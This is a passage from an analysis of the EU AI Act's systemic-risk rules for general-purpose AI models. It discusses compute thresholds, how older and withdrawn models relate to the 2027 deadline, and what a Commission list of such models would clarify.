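The middle row is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is only 5% above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4 would be a borderline case at that threshold, as Mistral Large is now. If the estimates have unbiased log-normal errors averaging a factor of 2.2, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each have about a 41% chance of exceeding the threshold too.

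At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, on the same assumptions, the chance of exceeding it falls to about 3% each for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 would exceed it only if Epoch AI had underestimated its compute by a factor of almost five, and Mistral Large only if by a factor of about nine.

A higher threshold would keep the presumption focused on the most advanced models as companies train larger ones. It would also spare smaller providers from notification and rebuttal for models that no longer stand out. The main argument for lowering the threshold is that better algorithms produce more capability from the same compute, as GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash illustrate.

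If the Commission raised the threshold, it would have to rely more on designation to cover efficient models like these. A threshold of 10^26 therefore makes sense only if the AI Office has enough staff and information to find dangerous models below it.

Raising the threshold would remove the presumption for models below the new threshold, but it would not cancel a designation. The provider of a designated model would still have to ask for reassessment.

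If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP took effect before 2 August 2027, the providers of the test-case models would probably never have to carry out the extra duties for these models, though they would still have the ordinary duties for general-purpose AI models. To leave three months for objections, the Commission would normally have to adopt the change by early May 2027.

### Withdrawn models and the 2027 deadline

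A provider may stop offering an old model before the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish retirement dates in their developer documentation, but a model retired from one service may still be available through another. A company can remove a model from its chatbot but still sell it through an API, or stop selling it directly while a cloud company still offers it.

Under the Commission's single-run rule, retiring the original Gemini 1.5 Pro would not end Google's duties if Google still sold a later version from the same pre-training run under another name.

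Article 111(3) makes no exception for models that providers have fully withdrawn. Read literally, it would require companies to bring even models they abandoned years before the Act existed into compliance by August 2027, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

It makes more sense to read most of the duties as ending once every version of a model is off the market and its provider has stopped developing it. Most of them concern a model that is in use or still in development, and the Commission describes the lifecycle as continuing while the model is in use. A provider has little reason to keep testing a withdrawn model for misuse by customers who can no longer use it.

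Two duties would still serve a purpose for a withdrawn model. Cybersecurity would matter because the provider may keep the model's parameters on its servers, where an attacker could steal them. A public summary of the training content could also help copyright holders find out whether the provider used their work. The Commission could reasonably insist on both, but it is unclear whether it has the power to do so once a model has been withdrawn.

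Withdrawing a model achieves much less when people can download it. If Meta took Llama 3.1 405B off its website, people could keep running their existing copies and other companies could continue to offer it. A closed model is easier to withdraw, but its provider could also bring it back. If OpenAI offered GPT-4 in the EU again after August 2027, the duties would apply at once because the transition period would be over.

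### What a list would settle

A list would add no duties for a provider whose model entered the category automatically, because the duties already apply. It would be more useful to a provider that believes its model is outside the category, because if the model appeared on the list, the provider would know that the Commission disagreed and could prepare its response.

Companies that modify models would know more clearly whether they have a provider's duties. Suppose a company fine-tunes Mistral Large with 10^23 FLOP and cannot find out or estimate how much compute Mistral used to train it. The company becomes a provider if its fine-tuning exceeds about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Listing Mistral Large as a systemic-risk model would therefore spare this company a provider's duties. A company planning a much larger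 modification would also know from the listing that it might become the provider of a new systemic-risk model.

Customers and researchers could use the list to check which models' providers have the extra duties. If an AI agent caused a serious incident, for example, they would know whether the provider of its underlying model had to report the incident to the AI Office.

The Commission could also resolve disputes about model families, such as the one the AI Accountability Lab raised over GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, by listing every version from the same pre-training run. Listing only "GPT-5.6" would leave the question open.

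### What a list would leave open

The Commission may have put a model on the list only because of its training compute, before anyone had tested it thoroughly, so being listed would not prove that the model is dangerous. It also would not prove that the provider is meeting its duties, since classification determines which rules apply and the AI Office checks compliance separately.

The Commission's list of systemic-risk models would probably not include compute figures. Providers have to submit these figures when they notify the Commission, but many companies keep them secret, and Article 52(6) requires the Commission to protect confidential business information. Outsiders would learn that a model is on the list, but not whether its training took 1.1 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates would therefore remain useful for comparing models and for judging the effects of a new threshold.

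A model could be missing from the list for several reasons:

- Its training compute is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it.
- The Commission has accepted a rebuttal.
- The provider has not notified the Commission, perhaps because its deadline is August 2027.
- The provider has not released the model yet, and the Commission is protecting a trade secret.
- The provider has withdrawn the model from the market.

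If the Commission published a list in early 2027 without GPT-4, readers could conclude that GPT-4 had never been a systemic-risk model, when the reason might be that OpenAI still had several months to notify the Commission. The Commission could prevent such misunderstandings by giving the legal ground and date for each entry, explaining how it treats older and withdrawn models, and keeping removed entries visible with the reason they were removed.
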